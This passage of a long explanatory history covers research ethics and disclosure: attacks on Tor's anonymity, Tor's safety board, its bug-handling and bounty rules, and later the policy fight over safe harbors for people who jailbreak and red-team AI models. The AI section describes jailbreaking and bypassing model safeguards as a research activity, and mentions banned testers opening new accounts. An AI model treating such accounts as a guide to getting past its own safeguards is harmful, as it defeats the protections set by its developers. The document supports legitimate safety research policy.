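In Cryptography Engineering's *Why the Tor attack matters*, the cryptographer Matthew Green admitted that it was hard to feel much sympathy for the people prosecutors charged. But he saw no reason to think they were the only ones affected, and he estimated that the attack might have exposed thousands of users. Green allowed that the researchers might have taken strict precautions to protect bystanders, but the university had not mentioned any. There was also no sign that its institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects, had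 looked at the project.

A former CERT employee replied to Green that staff there did discuss ethics, and that some of the work might be classified, which would explain the silence. Green doubted that the work was classified, because the researchers had offered to present it at a public conference. He argued that a university should not house a unit that follows looser rules than its other researchers, just as a hospital should not house a unit that runs unapproved experiments on patients.

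For anyone designing a safer experiment, the subpoena matters more than the alleged payment. Researchers who don't want to help the police can still be forced to hand over the data they have collected, so the only dependable protection is not to collect it.

### An attack that Tor welcomed

While the questions about Carnegie Mellon were still open, researchers at MIT and in Qatar published another attack on onion services, and Tor's response was friendly. In *Circuit Fingerprinting Attacks*, Kwon, AlSabah and colleagues (2015) asked what a guard could learn by counting the cells that pass through it. Their attack injected nothing into the traffic, its victims could not detect it, and an attacker could even apply it to old recordings.

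The researchers used their own clients on the live network. In one experiment, they set up an onion service with copies of other sites' pages and had five clients visit it for an hour at a time, pausing as a person reading would. They repeated this more than 20 times over two months. In other experiments, their clients visited real onion services, from a public search engine's list of more than 1,000, and popular ordinary websites for comparison.

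Circuits used for onion services behave differently from ordinary circuits, which last around ten minutes. In hour-long tests, the circuit that a service keeps open to its introduction point stayed active throughout, and the service sent exactly three cells along it, all at the start. A guard's operator who sees this pattern can guess that the guard is serving an onion service, and can estimate the service's popularity from the number of cells the service receives on that circuit.

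Kwon and colleagues used such patterns to recognize more than 98 percent of onion service circuits, and mistook fewer than 0.1 percent of other circuits for them. A second method, for an attacker who sees most of a client's circuits, needed only the first 20 cells. The researchers then tried to identify which site somebody was visiting. With 50 sites on a watch list, they identified 88 percent of visits to those sites, and wrongly reported a visit in at least 2.9 percent of other cases. When they tried to identify the servers instead, they succeeded 88 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 7.8 percent.

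The Tor Project's *A technical summary of the Usenix fingerprinting paper* called the work "well-written" but questioned whether the last step would succeed outside the laboratory. The researchers had used about 1,000 front pages, while search engines had found millions of onion service pages. If a guard saw 1,000 visits to onion services and ten were to sites on the watch list, at the published rates it would correctly report about nine of the ten. It would also wrongly report about 29 of the other 990, so about three out of four reports would be false.

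By the same kind of calculation, the first step is much more reliable. Bentham's Gaze put onion services at about 3 percent of Tor's traffic. If they also account for 3 percent of circuits, then in every 100,000 circuits a guard would correctly flag about 2,940 as onion-service circuits and wrongly flag fewer than 100. So the attack could fairly reliably show that a person was using or running an onion service, but not which one. Even that could be dangerous for the person in a country where few people use onion services.

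Kwon and colleagues also proposed a defense in which Tor would send dummy cells as padding to make all types of circuit look alike, as AlSabah explained in MIT News' *Shoring up Tor*. Tor developer David Goulet said in the same article that his colleagues were considering the idea but wanted firmer proof that it worked. The Tor Project acknowledged that it had never tried to hide the difference between circuits. It expected a little padding to defeat the published method, and wanted to know how hard it would be to build a new method that worked despite padding.

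Padding, which means filling Tor's links with dummy traffic, uses bandwidth that volunteers supply. One developer told readers who wanted it that the most effective scheme he knew of would at least triple the traffic. The padding would also have to extend past the guard to the second relay, because in this attack the attacker runs the guard.

Tor had a repair for the 2014 fault within weeks of finding it, but had none ready for the 2015 weakness when Kwon and colleagues published. In that respect the 2015 paper might have helped attackers more, yet Tor praised it. In 2014 Tor had objected to the researchers' treatment of users and their silence toward the developers, not to research into breaking anonymity.

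### From a meeting to a board

At a meeting in October 2015, a month before the allegation against the FBI, Tor's developers drew up six guidelines for ethical research and a plan for a review group of developers and researchers. Researchers would tell the group their plans, privately if they liked, and revise them in response to its comments. Aaron reported the results of the meeting to the developers' mailing list in *Guidelines and processes for ethical Tor research*.

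The Tor Project's early wiki page *Ethical Tor research* addressed the practical problems of reviewing research plans. The developers had little time, so a researcher who heard nothing within perhaps seven days could go ahead. Outside researchers could help with the reviews if they promised not to exploit what they learned about a rival's plans. To encourage compliance, the drafters wanted conferences to reject papers whose authors had ignored the process, and Tor to criticize such work in public.

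A fuller draft, the Tor Project's *Ethical Tor Research*, took its principles from medicine. It argued that research on people's data is research on people, and that some experiments cannot be justified because they cannot be done without causing unacceptable harm. As a test, it suggested that a study is probably dubious if its subjects would object on learning about it in advance. The draft ruled out running an onion service directory to collect the addresses of services and then publish or visit them, and setting up exit relays to spy on traffic.

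One reader objected that restraint by well-meaning researchers does nothing to stop anyone else. The drafters had already accepted this, writing that only better software, not guidelines, could restrain unscrupulous people. The reader also asked how Tor's supporters could answer the charge that people use it only for crime if they refused to find out what people use it for. That question is harder to answer, because a rule strict enough to prevent all harm would also prevent useful measurements.

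The Tor Research Safety Board, whose first numbered cases date from 2016, replaced the drafts. Its guidelines have since grown to nine. The 2014 attack seems to have broken some of them, if the Software Engineering Institute ran those relays, as the court record suggests.

| Guideline | The 2014 attack |
|---|---|
| Use a test network whenever possible | Ran on the live network |
| Attack only yourself or your own traffic | Marked strangers' requests |
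| Collect only data that is safe to make public | Linked people's addresses to onion services |
| Collect no data you don't need | Unknown |
| Take reasonable security precautions | Sent names that other relays could read; protection of stored data unknown |
| Limit the detail of the data, for example by adding noise | Recorded at least one user's exact address |
| Make sure the benefits outweigh the risks | No public assessment |
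| Consider what other people's data could add | Left marks that others might have recorded |
| Consider whether users meant the data to be private | Targeted people who were using onion services to stay hidden |

The guideline about publishable data is probably the most demanding. The Tor Research Safety Board explains that possessing sensitive data can endanger users, even if the researcher never intends to share it. The subpoena to Carnegie Mellon is a clear example.

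A researcher who wants advice writes an assessment that answers four questions:

1. What do you hope to learn, and why is that useful to the world?
2. What exactly will you do, what will you collect, and how will you keep it safe?
3. What attacks or risks could your actions or your data create or assist, and how well have you dealt with each?
4. Why do the benefits outweigh the risks that remain?

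The third question covers harm that other people might do with the researcher's work. Answering it honestly would have exposed the problem with the 2014 mark. The board then suggests ways to make the experiment safer, or says which parts seem too dangerous to attempt. It keeps the assessment confidential at first, then encourages the researcher to publish it with the finished paper.

The board lists 12 members, including Dingledine and Rob Jansen, the creator of Shadow. Two others are George Danezis, who had helped devise the 2005 congestion attack, and Marc Juarez, who had published doubts about the accuracy of the kind of website fingerprinting that Kwon and colleagues used. Most members are professors or other researchers in online security and privacy, and the board presents them as more neutral than Tor's staff would be. They understand the attacks, whereas the contributor to Tor's 2011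 ethics panel had doubted that university ethics boards would. But many of them study Tor for a living, and nobody on the list obviously represents its users.

### Advice without a veto

The board cannot forbid an experiment. It calls itself a safety board rather than an ethics board, does not replace a university's review, and does not require researchers to consult it. It has dropped the idea that conferences should enforce Tor's process. It now asks only that reviewers satisfy themselves that a study was safe, consulting the guidelines if they need ideas.

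In 2014, Black Hat accepted a talk whose summary said that the speakers had tried their attack on the live Tor network, and their relays kept running for about another month. An organizer who asked whose traffic the speakers had attacked, and whether they had stopped, could have alerted Tor in early June.

The board's main leverage comes from the operators of the directory authorities, who have been more willing to remove suspicious-looking relays since the Carnegie Mellon attack. Researchers who run relays unannounced may lose them partway through an experiment. The board says that if the operators know about a study and can read why it is worth the risk, they will probably not remove its relays.

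The threat of removal gives a cooperative researcher a selfish reason to ask for advice, but it works only on people who need to run relays and whose relays the authorities can spot. The 2014 group was easy to spot because its 115 machines were in two blocks of addresses. A more careful attacker would spread them out. Kwon and colleagues ran their experiments with their own clients and onion service, so the threat would have had little effect on them. It also wouldn't deter an internet provider that only records traffic.

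The board's four published cases show the kinds of research it can make possible. In one, researchers asked about running onion service directories to measure how long onion services last. The 2014 attackers sent their marks from such directories, and the 2015 draft had forbidden something close to this. In another, researchers planned to measure the popularity of onion services from middle relays. A third concerns whether people can reach the bridges built into Tor Browser, and a fourth concerns the cultures and communities of the "dark web". One reader had asked how anyone would find out what people use Tor for, and studies like these can begin to answer that.

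In June 2026 the board's public list still ended in 2017, with the last three cases marked "under review". The board was still inviting submissions, and it keeps cases confidential until researchers are ready to publish, so it may have received cases since then that are not listed. It had hoped to build a library of good assessments for later researchers to copy, but after a decade the library has four entries.

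## 2016 to 2020: Tor's rules on reporting, secrecy, payment and credit

The safety board advises researchers before they run an experiment, while separate rules cover how Tor's developers handle reported faults in the software. In September 2016, Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's three designers, asked colleagues to correct the Tor Project's *Draft tor software security issue response policy, v3*. By May 2017, they were already following the draft to find out where it failed, he told a mailing list in *Latest draft policy on handling tor security issues* (Mathewson, 2017). The team that maintains the network software adopted the policy provisionally on March 31, 2020, and planned to make it final that August.

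In the Tor Project's *Tor software security issue response policy* (2020), the developers admit that they had made most of their earlier decisions about faults "under stress and pressure". They wanted to settle such decisions in advance so that they could act faster. The rule "When in doubt, protect users" overrides the rest of the policy, so the developers should not follow any other part if doing so would harm users. They wrote the text for honest people of good intent and did not try to close every loophole. That suits a small team that needs to act quickly, but it gives researchers few firm commitments, since the developers can set aside any promise if they think users' safety requires it.

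### Sorting faults by severity

The developers first check whether a fault is already public. If it is, they fix it publicly, because secrecy would no longer protect anyone. They also put each fault in one of five classes.

| Class | Examples | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Matching traffic at both ends of a path; waiting a long time to become somebody's guard; website fingerprinting | Discuss it in public and ask researchers for help |
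| Low | A crash that only the program's own user can cause; a weak backup protection with no known attack | Discuss it on the public bug tracker and fix it in the development version |
| Medium | A remote crash that affects only relays; a fault in a setup that almost nobody uses | Keep it private and try to release several fixes together |
| High | A fault that lets an attacker make a user's software reveal who she is; a remote crash of onion services; a way to impersonate a relay | Keep it private and fix all affected versions at once, as soon as they can |
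| Critical | A way to run the attacker's own code on somebody else's machine | The same as for high |

The low class also includes harm to users who ignored a warning and attacks by opponents Tor does not try to resist, such as someone who already controls the user's computer. Faults in outside software that Tor depends on, such as Firefox, are reported to that software's developers under their own rules.

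The critical class was new in 2020; the 2016 draft had rated remote code execution as high. *TROVE*, the Tor Project's public registry of faults in Tor's software, has entries from 2016 to 2025, and none is rated critical.

A weakness belongs in the research class, whatever its severity, if nobody knows a good fix that Tor's developers could build. The developers wrote that such problems sometimes matter as much as any high-severity fault, but that the team should not keep these problems private. Secrecy gives developers time to prepare a repair, but when nobody knows of one, it mostly keeps away people who might have helped. Of all Tor's rules, this one is probably the most relevant to AI models, since a jailbreak may have no complete fix either.

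### Who learns of a secret fault

Tor asks anyone who finds a serious, unpublished fault to email its security list. The developers warn that they are more likely to miss reports sent any other way. The core developers of the affected software and Dingledine, the research director, learn of the fault immediately, and they work on a repair with the finder. They may bring in a few outsiders to test it. Everyone else, including most of the packagers who prepare Tor for operating systems such as Debian, hears in advance only that a fix is coming and roughly how serious the fault is. Tor releases the details with the repair.

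The advance notices are short. *Upcoming releases this week, all series, with security fix* (Mathewson, 2020) described the problem only as a medium-severity denial-of-service attack (one that knocks a service out or slows it down) on a fairly uncommon configuration. It gave readers three or four days to prepare. *Upcoming releases next week to fix denial-of-service bugs in Tor* (Mathewson, 2021) gave them about a week in March 2021. *Security releases tomorrow for Tor* (Mathewson, 2017) gave them one day in November 2017. Mathewson apologized in it for the short notice; he had moved the release forward to meet other projects' deadlines.

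Tor keeps some details of faults private even after releasing the repairs. According to a May 2026 message on the security site Openwall (2026), which passed on Tor's list of newly repaired faults, the tickets describing them were still closed to outsiders. Because the repairs are in public code, this secrecy can delay attackers only briefly, but that may give many relay operators enough time to update.

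For each fault they keep secret, the developers also promise to open an empty public ticket and assign a registry number, so that outsiders can see that something is pending. They have not always done so. Tails, an operating system that sends its traffic through Tor, follows Tor's policy with some exceptions. Its team could find no public ticket for one fault that Tor was handling privately.

The Tails team also quotes sentences from Tor's policy that do not appear in the 2020 text, so Tor's developers must have revised it. In the newer wording, they always announce high and critical fixes in advance but only "may" announce others, whereas in 2020 they had promised notice of medium fixes too. They seem to have kept the research class, because the Tails policy has its own list of research questions and applies Tor's guidelines to it.

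The email channel worked badly for some time. The Tor Project's *Security issue intake process*, an undated internal proposal, called the handling of outside reports "lacking and problematic", partly because encrypted spam was hiding real reports. It proposed a new address and a named person on each team who would open a confidential ticket for every report. Tor's bounty page had switched to the new address by February 2024.

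### Up to 60 days of secrecy

Researchers often want to save a finding for a conference talk. Tor's developers would rather release a fix right away, but they will hold it until the day of the talk if the researcher asks for no more than 60 days. The embargo ends early if the fault becomes public some other way, if somebody else finds it, or if the developers have reason to believe someone is using it against real users. They then try to warn the researcher and still acknowledge the work, but they put users first. If the attack is already harming people, the developers may also describe it publicly before they have a fix.

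Under the exception for attacks on real users, researchers who test an attack on the public lose the right to have Tor keep it secret. This would have settled the 2014 case. The relays were marking strangers' requests, so the researchers behind them could not have claimed an embargo, regardless of their plans for a talk.

Tor's embargo limit is short by conference standards. The 2014 researchers had proposed their talk by April 4, and they had not yet given it when Black Hat canceled it on July 21, at least 108 days later. Anyone who reported a fault on the day they proposed such a talk would need a longer embargo than Tor allows. To keep the fault secret until the talk, they would have to delay reporting it, and users would be no safer in the meantime. A longer embargo would not help users either, because it would delay the release of a finished fix. It is better for researchers to report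 early and let the fix come out before the talk, which would make the talk less surprising but still let them receive credit.

The 60-day limit applies only to how long a researcher can ask Tor to wait. The developers set no deadline for themselves, so a researcher who thinks they are taking too long can't point to a missed date. They fix high-severity faults as soon as they can, and medium-severity ones when they have a batch ready.

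### Credit and public identifiers

Tor credits whoever reports a fault, unless the person asks it not to. Notes attached to the 2016 draft contain a harsher line, "We will not credit people who do not disclose", which the developers left out of the 2020 policy. The finder doesn't need to give a real name. In the release notes for *Tor stable 0.4.8.24 and 0.4.9.7* (Tor Project, 2026), the developers thanked everyone who had reported faults and credited Brian Carpenter (geeknik) with reporting one. The copy of the notes on Openwall credits "cypherpunks" and "Fwame" with reporting others in the same release.

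Each secret fault gets a number in Tor's own registry, and the serious ones are also meant to get a CVE number, an identifier from a catalog used across the software industry. In the 2016 draft, the answer to whether Tor would request CVE numbers was "Dunno". In the 2020 policy, Tor promises them for high and critical faults, but a reminder at the foot of its registry is to request them for medium faults as well. In practice, many medium faults have one, and the registry lists none for several high ones. CVE numbers matter to researchers because they can show them to an employer who has never heard of Tor.

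### Who pays for faults

In December 2015, a month after accusing the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon, the Tor Project announced that it would start paying for bug reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Tor Offers $4,000 Per Flaw in Public Bug Bounty Program*, a private program began in January 2016. Its participants found three ways to crash or stall the software and four memory faults that occurred only in unusual conditions.

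Tor's bug bounty program was private at first. Georg Koppen, who led the Tor Browser team, described this period in *Tor Project Launches Public Bug Bounty Program*, published by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. The developers invited a few researchers, learned how much work it took to answer reports promptly and fix the faults, and invited more researchers as they got better at this. Koppen was surprised that the researchers also found faults in other software that Tor uses or provides. The program opened to everyone on HackerOne's website on July 20, 2017, with support from the Open Technology Fund.

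The Tor Project's first public rules offered $100 to $500 for low-severity faults in the network software, $500 to $2,000 for medium ones and $2,000 to $4,000 for high ones. Lesser finds could earn stickers or a t-shirt. Tor Browser had a separate scale, which offered $3,000 for a way to run code by exploiting Tor's own changes to the browser, or $6,000 if it worked at the highest security setting. Tor paid these browser rewards only if the finder could not claim the money from Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

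The rules also listed what Tor would not pay for, including traffic confirmation and website fingerprinting. The developers explained that these attacks arise from open research questions, not bugs. Tor might try to defend against some of them, but no one should consider those defenses strong.

On April 8, 2021, the rules changed twice. In the afternoon the Tor Project added that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that has since paused, would pay the rewards, and it added a safe harbor. About four hours later it removed the price list and the exclusions. Tor's developers still decided what counted as a vulnerability, but the fund's panel decided whether to pay. In May 2026 the page still mentioned tiers with a price range, without giving any prices. (It had also just gained a rule against AI-written reports that nobody has checked by hand.)

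In the safe harbor, the Tor Project treats research that follows its bounty rules as authorized and promises that "we will not initiate legal action against you". If somebody else takes the researcher to court, it will take steps to make it known that the research complied. It cannot promise much more, because volunteers own the relays, and a prosecutor or relay operator may disagree with the Tor Project about what a researcher was allowed to do. The rules also don't specify which tests comply, and they don't mention the safety board's guidelines, which would have been the obvious standard.

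### Website fingerprinting: a problem without a fix

An attacker who uses website fingerprinting tries to identify the site a person is visiting from the pattern of her encrypted traffic. He first visits many sites through Tor and records the size, timing and direction of the data each one produces. A page with one large picture produces a different pattern from a page with forty small ones. He then trains a program on the recordings and runs it on a stranger's traffic. Unlike traffic confirmation, this requires watching only one end of the path, such as the guard or the link between the user and her guard.

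When Kwon and colleagues used a version of this in 2015, Tor's developers objected that it might not work outside a laboratory. Their bounty rules referred researchers to a Tor blog post criticizing such papers. False alarms are again the main obstacle. In Perry's example, an attacker watches a million page visits, of which 100 are to the site he cares about. His program flags 90 percent of those visits and 0.1 percent of the others. He gets 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the alerts are correct. For half of them to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about one visit in 11,000. Researchers can miss this problem if they test in a so-called closed world, where the attacker already knows that the user is visiting one of the sites on his list. Perry adds that the attack is even harder for an observer outside the guard, because Tor mixes the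 traffic of several circuits on one connection.

But the same arithmetic shows how the attack could become practical. Suppose the attacker has another clue that narrows the million visits to 10,000 and keeps all 100 that he wants. He now gets 90 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 90 percent are correct, even though the program is no more accurate than before. Perry lists several such clues, including advertising records, a website's own logs, and the distinctive way in which Tor connects to onion services. He accepts that the last of these can make website fingerprinting realistic. The critique is therefore a good answer to a paper that relies on traffic patterns alone, but it is weaker against an attacker who also has other information.

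Tor Browser used to supply such a clue. With one setting on, it loaded an ordinary site and, if the site offered an onion address, switched to it automatically. A guard's operator could recognize that sequence and, because few sites offered the switch, had only a short list to consider. The browser's developers removed the setting. Working on a research problem in public can thus lead to useful repairs even when nobody can solve the whole problem.

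The main defense is padding. In *Tor's Open Research Topics* (mikeperry, 2018), Perry described a version that the developers were then deploying against fingerprinting at the guard. The user's software and the middle relay agree on a target pattern and add dummy cells only when the real traffic departs from it. This method never delays real data and uses less bandwidth than constant padding. Perry asked researchers whether it could also weaken traffic confirmation, and with how much overhead.

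The results so far are modest. According to Perry's threat model, the deployed padding includes fixed patterns that disguise how clients connect to onion services, but an attacker can still recognize the connections by looking at several circuits together. Another kind of padding makes the traffic records that internet companies keep less detailed, so an observer has to work with half-hour periods instead of 15-second ones. A newer design generates a new pattern for each circuit, so an attacker has no stable pattern to train on. It beat Tor's current padding in simulations, but Tor has not deployed it.

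### Three findings under the policy

Suppose a researcher finds a way to crash relays remotely. Under Tor's 2020 rules, this is a medium-severity fault because it affects neither users' software nor onion services. The researcher emails the security list, and the developers keep the fault private until they release a batch of fixes. The 2017 bounty rules offered $500 to $2,000 for a medium-severity fault.

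The medium rating is debatable, because crashing relays can help an attacker unmask people. In the Tor Project's *Upcoming Tor security releases to fix a denial-of-service issue*, the developers warned that any such attack could aid traffic analysis. If an attacker keeps crashing the guard a user depends on, her client must keep choosing replacements. If he runs guards with 5 percent of the capacity, the chance that ten replacements include at least one of his is

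1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

The developers seem to have come to accept this view. In the registry, they rated one remote crash of relays medium severity in 2017 and another high in 2023.

A leak that reveals users' internet addresses is easier to classify. If an attacker can trigger it remotely, it is a high-severity fault. The developers prepare fixes for all affected versions at once, announce them in advance and request a CVE number. No embargo applies if someone is already using the leak against people. Under the 2017 rules, reporting such a leak in the network software could earn $2,000 to $4,000. A report of a fault that made Tor Browser bypass Tor and connect directly to an address the attacker chose earned $3,000. But if the address leaks only because a user shared files over BitTorrent against Tor's advice, it counts as low severity or as no fault at all under the policy.

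If the researcher has a fingerprinting program that makes half as many mistakes as the best earlier one, that is a research problem, however many users it affects. The developers discuss it in public, and the researcher gets neither a bounty nor a CVE number. An embargo would serve no purpose because no fix is waiting for release.

The answer changes if the method depends on something the developers can repair. An exit relay remembers the addresses of sites its users have recently looked up, and researchers showed that an attacker could query this memory to learn whether anyone had visited a given site. This makes fingerprinting more accurate, especially for unpopular sites. Tor's registry lists the flaw as a fault of medium severity from 2021, because the developers could at least make the timing of the memory less informative. Perry reports that part of the problem remains. A paper can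 therefore contain both a research problem and an ordinary fault, and its authors may not be able to tell them apart.

### Research that Tor adopts

Someone who finds a research problem can still hope to change Tor. In 2018 the Tor Project published advice for doing this, listing seven goals in order of difficulty. Researchers should show why the work matters, measure it in a standard way, let others reproduce it, consider all its consequences, fit it to Tor's present and planned design, write good code, and stay in touch with the developers. According to the post, much published research meets only the first two goals. A new defense might improve anonymity but slow the network or break older versions, and if the researchers don't examine these effects, Tor's few developers have to. Often they can't, so the idea isn't adopted.

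One of the post's two main examples is ntor, the method by which a client and a relay now agree on a secret key. Its designers compared it with the older method and with rival proposals, and found that one of the rivals would have let an attacker impersonate a server. They gave security proofs and speed measurements, then used similar formal methods in a second paper to assess the competing designs. Tor's developers could see what was wrong with the alternatives and how the change would affect performance.

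The other example is KIST, which changed how a relay decides what to send next. A relay running KIST uses information from its operating system to check how congested its connections are, and sends only as much as they can take. It also ranks all its circuits together instead of one connection at a time. The researchers worked closely with Tor's developers through several rounds of testing, and there were enough paid or volunteer hours to finish the code. The new code also brought new faults. Tor's registry lists two medium-severity faults in KIST from 2018 and 2019, one of which let an attacker exhaust a relay's memory.

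Both examples are improvements to Tor that did not begin as attacks on users' anonymity. They show that the Tor Project adopts good engineering, but they are weak evidence that Tor will change in response when someone publishes a better way to unmask people. Guards are a better example of that.

### Why report a finding that earns nothing?

Researchers with a new fingerprinting method may see little reason to tell Tor first, because they will get no money for it and can publish the work their careers depend on either way. The developers knew that payment rules can discourage reports. One argument in the Tor Project's intake proposal against taking all reports through HackerOne was that some people might stay silent if "the bounty dynamics do not fit".

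For a true research problem, this probably does limited harm. Advance notice is valuable mainly because it gives the developers time to prepare a repair. If no repair is possible, going without notice means they lose a few months of thinking about the problem, but users are about as exposed as they would have been. Academics have kept publishing on fingerprinting without a bounty, and most of these researchers value a paper that Tor's developers take seriously more than a few hundred dollars.

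The objection is much stronger for findings that only look unfixable. The 2017 bounty rules listed the 2014 "relay early" attack as an example of what Tor would not pay for, because it was a form of traffic confirmation. Yet the developers had repaired the fault that made the attack so effective within weeks of finding it, and advance notice would have spared users months of exposure. A researcher who found a similar attack in 2018 and read the exclusions could reasonably have concluded that Tor did not want to hear about it privately. The 2020 policy is better because Tor asks people to email any serious, unpublished flaw and lets the developers sort the reports. But the policy sorts attacks by whether anyone knows a fix, while the bounty rules sorted them by type, and researchers looking for payment would have read the bounty rules first.

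One remedy would be to pay for research problems, though it is difficult to set a price when a method's accuracy depends so heavily on the data its authors chose. Tor's bounty did set one for browser fingerprinting, which recognizes a person's browser by its settings, paying $100 to $1,000 depending on the method's accuracy. A cheaper remedy would be to pay for any repairable fault inside a larger attack, even if the attack as a whole is out of scope. That would give researchers a reason to show Tor's developers their work before publication, without committing a nonprofit to pay for every new paper on traffic analysis.

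## 2023 to 2026: AI developers move from banning testers to authorising some of them

To test a closed AI model, researchers need an account with the company that runs it, and in 2023 most leading developers could close the account of anyone who attacked the model. That July, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found uneven progress more than a year after the promise. Some companies paid for reports of security faults, but few encouraged outside safety research or protected the people who did it.

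### What testers risked in early 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. A company could close a tester's account or sue, and only three of the seven had a visible appeals process.

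The clearest case involved Midjourney, which sells an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, found that the generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the work, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

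The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended researchers' accounts over their research. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot judge how common suspensions were. It describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

Even an unlikely ban can influence what people choose to study, especially if they need the same account for the rest of their work. Longpre and colleagues heard from fellow researchers who might pick a tamer subject, such as text instead of images, or share a finding only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 instead, because they could download it and attack it on their own machines. These informal conversations were with people who had done such research anyway, and left out anyone the rules had deterred. The effect was therefore probably larger than the conversations suggest, but they can't be used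 to measure its size.

Researchers could also ask for permission. Some companies had access programs or invited outsiders to test a model before its release. But the companies chose the participants and often did not notify rejected applicants. Many researchers had the impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. The authors emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted, and got no reply.

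Several developers already had safe harbors, but these covered traditional security faults, such as a flaw that gave access to another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A tester could therefore follow the rules as she understood them and later learn that the company disagreed.

The researchers listed two partial exceptions in a summary of their paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if testers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, but the researchers still found it unclear which activities OpenAI meant.

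### Two protections, and what researchers would owe

The paper came out in March 2024 with an open letter. More than 350 people eventually signed the letter, asking AI developers to make two voluntary commitments.

The first was a legal safe harbor, in which the company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy. The company would also treat that research as authorized and waive any terms of use that forbade it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company could not be the only judge of good faith.

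The second was a technical safe harbor, or protection from bans. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would explain suspensions, hear appeals, and restore any account it suspended by mistake. It would also offer an access program with independent reviewers and not refuse research because the results might embarrass it.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report faults promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep the details of a fault secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

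Tor's 60-day limit restricts how long a researcher can ask the developers to wait, while the 90 days in the AI proposal would limit how long a company could keep a researcher quiet. AI testers need such a limit more, because a company has little reason of its own to end the secrecy.

The legal promise is similar to the one Tor added to its bounty rules in 2021. Tor has no user accounts, so it has no exact counterpart to the promise about bans. The closest is the safety board's assurance that researchers who explain their study in advance will probably keep their relays.

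Longpre and colleagues sketched a similar arrangement for AI. Before starting, a researcher would file a form giving her name, institution, account key, topics and timetable. If the company's monitoring later flagged her account, staff would look up the form and check whether she belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched her plan, and whether she had published anything without telling the company first. If she had not filed a form, the company could suspend her account. A researcher who lost her account despite filing the form could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a period such as 30 days.

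### What US law adds

Two US laws worry people who test AI models. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which allows lawsuits, and in many cases prosecutions, over unauthorized access to a computer. A developer could argue that anyone who uses a model in a way the terms forbid has exceeded their authorization, though it is unclear how the law applies to someone who only tricks a model into answering. In 2022 the Justice Department said federal prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. It defined this as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, designed to avoid harm, and used primarily to promote security or safety.

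The policy restrains only prosecutors, so a developer can still sue. It also covers only security research. A tester who shows that a chatbot treats one ethnic group worse than another has found a serious fault, but perhaps not a security flaw. HackerOne, the bug bounty company that hosts Tor's program, had pressed the department to say how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

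The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office, and security researchers already had an exemption. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another covering research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics asked the office to widen the proposed exemption to all research on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

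The opponents included the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that terms of use, not technical locks, were stopping the researchers, and that the Copyright Office had no power over those terms.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, largely agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she found that the research was probably lawful in itself, but recommended denying the exemption because it would not stop a company that runs a closed model from shutting out a researcher. In support, she quoted Longpre and colleagues' own paper, where they conceded that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

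The Register also doubted that the researchers were breaking Section 1201. Testers who open a new account after a ban still log in with a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. She added in a footnote that she was not endorsing the practice. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which worked with the Hacking Policy Council, reports that she reached the same conclusion about jailbreak prompts and about bypassing limits on how fast a user can send requests.

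The Library of Congress (2024) therefore included no exemption for AI research in its final rule, which took effect on October 28, 2024. But if a company threatens to sue a jailbreaker under Section 1201, the jailbreaker can now cite the Copyright Office's view that the section does not apply. A court could disagree, and the office's reasoning does not cover breaking encryption or lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An official said in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that the office had not judged the research itself.

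Testers had some reason to fear a lawsuit. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over its articles, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims and alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking. But the newspaper was an opponent in an expensive copyright case, and Longpre and colleagues cite no lawsuit by an AI developer against an academic who had reported a jailbreak. Most testers were more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

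The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of December 7, 2026 for supporters of new exemptions to submit their evidence. The next three-year period begins in October 2027. Even a favorable decision would provide only half of what the open letter asked for, because neither an exemption from Section 1201 nor a promise by prosecutors would stop a company from banning a customer.

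### Anthropic pays for jailbreaks

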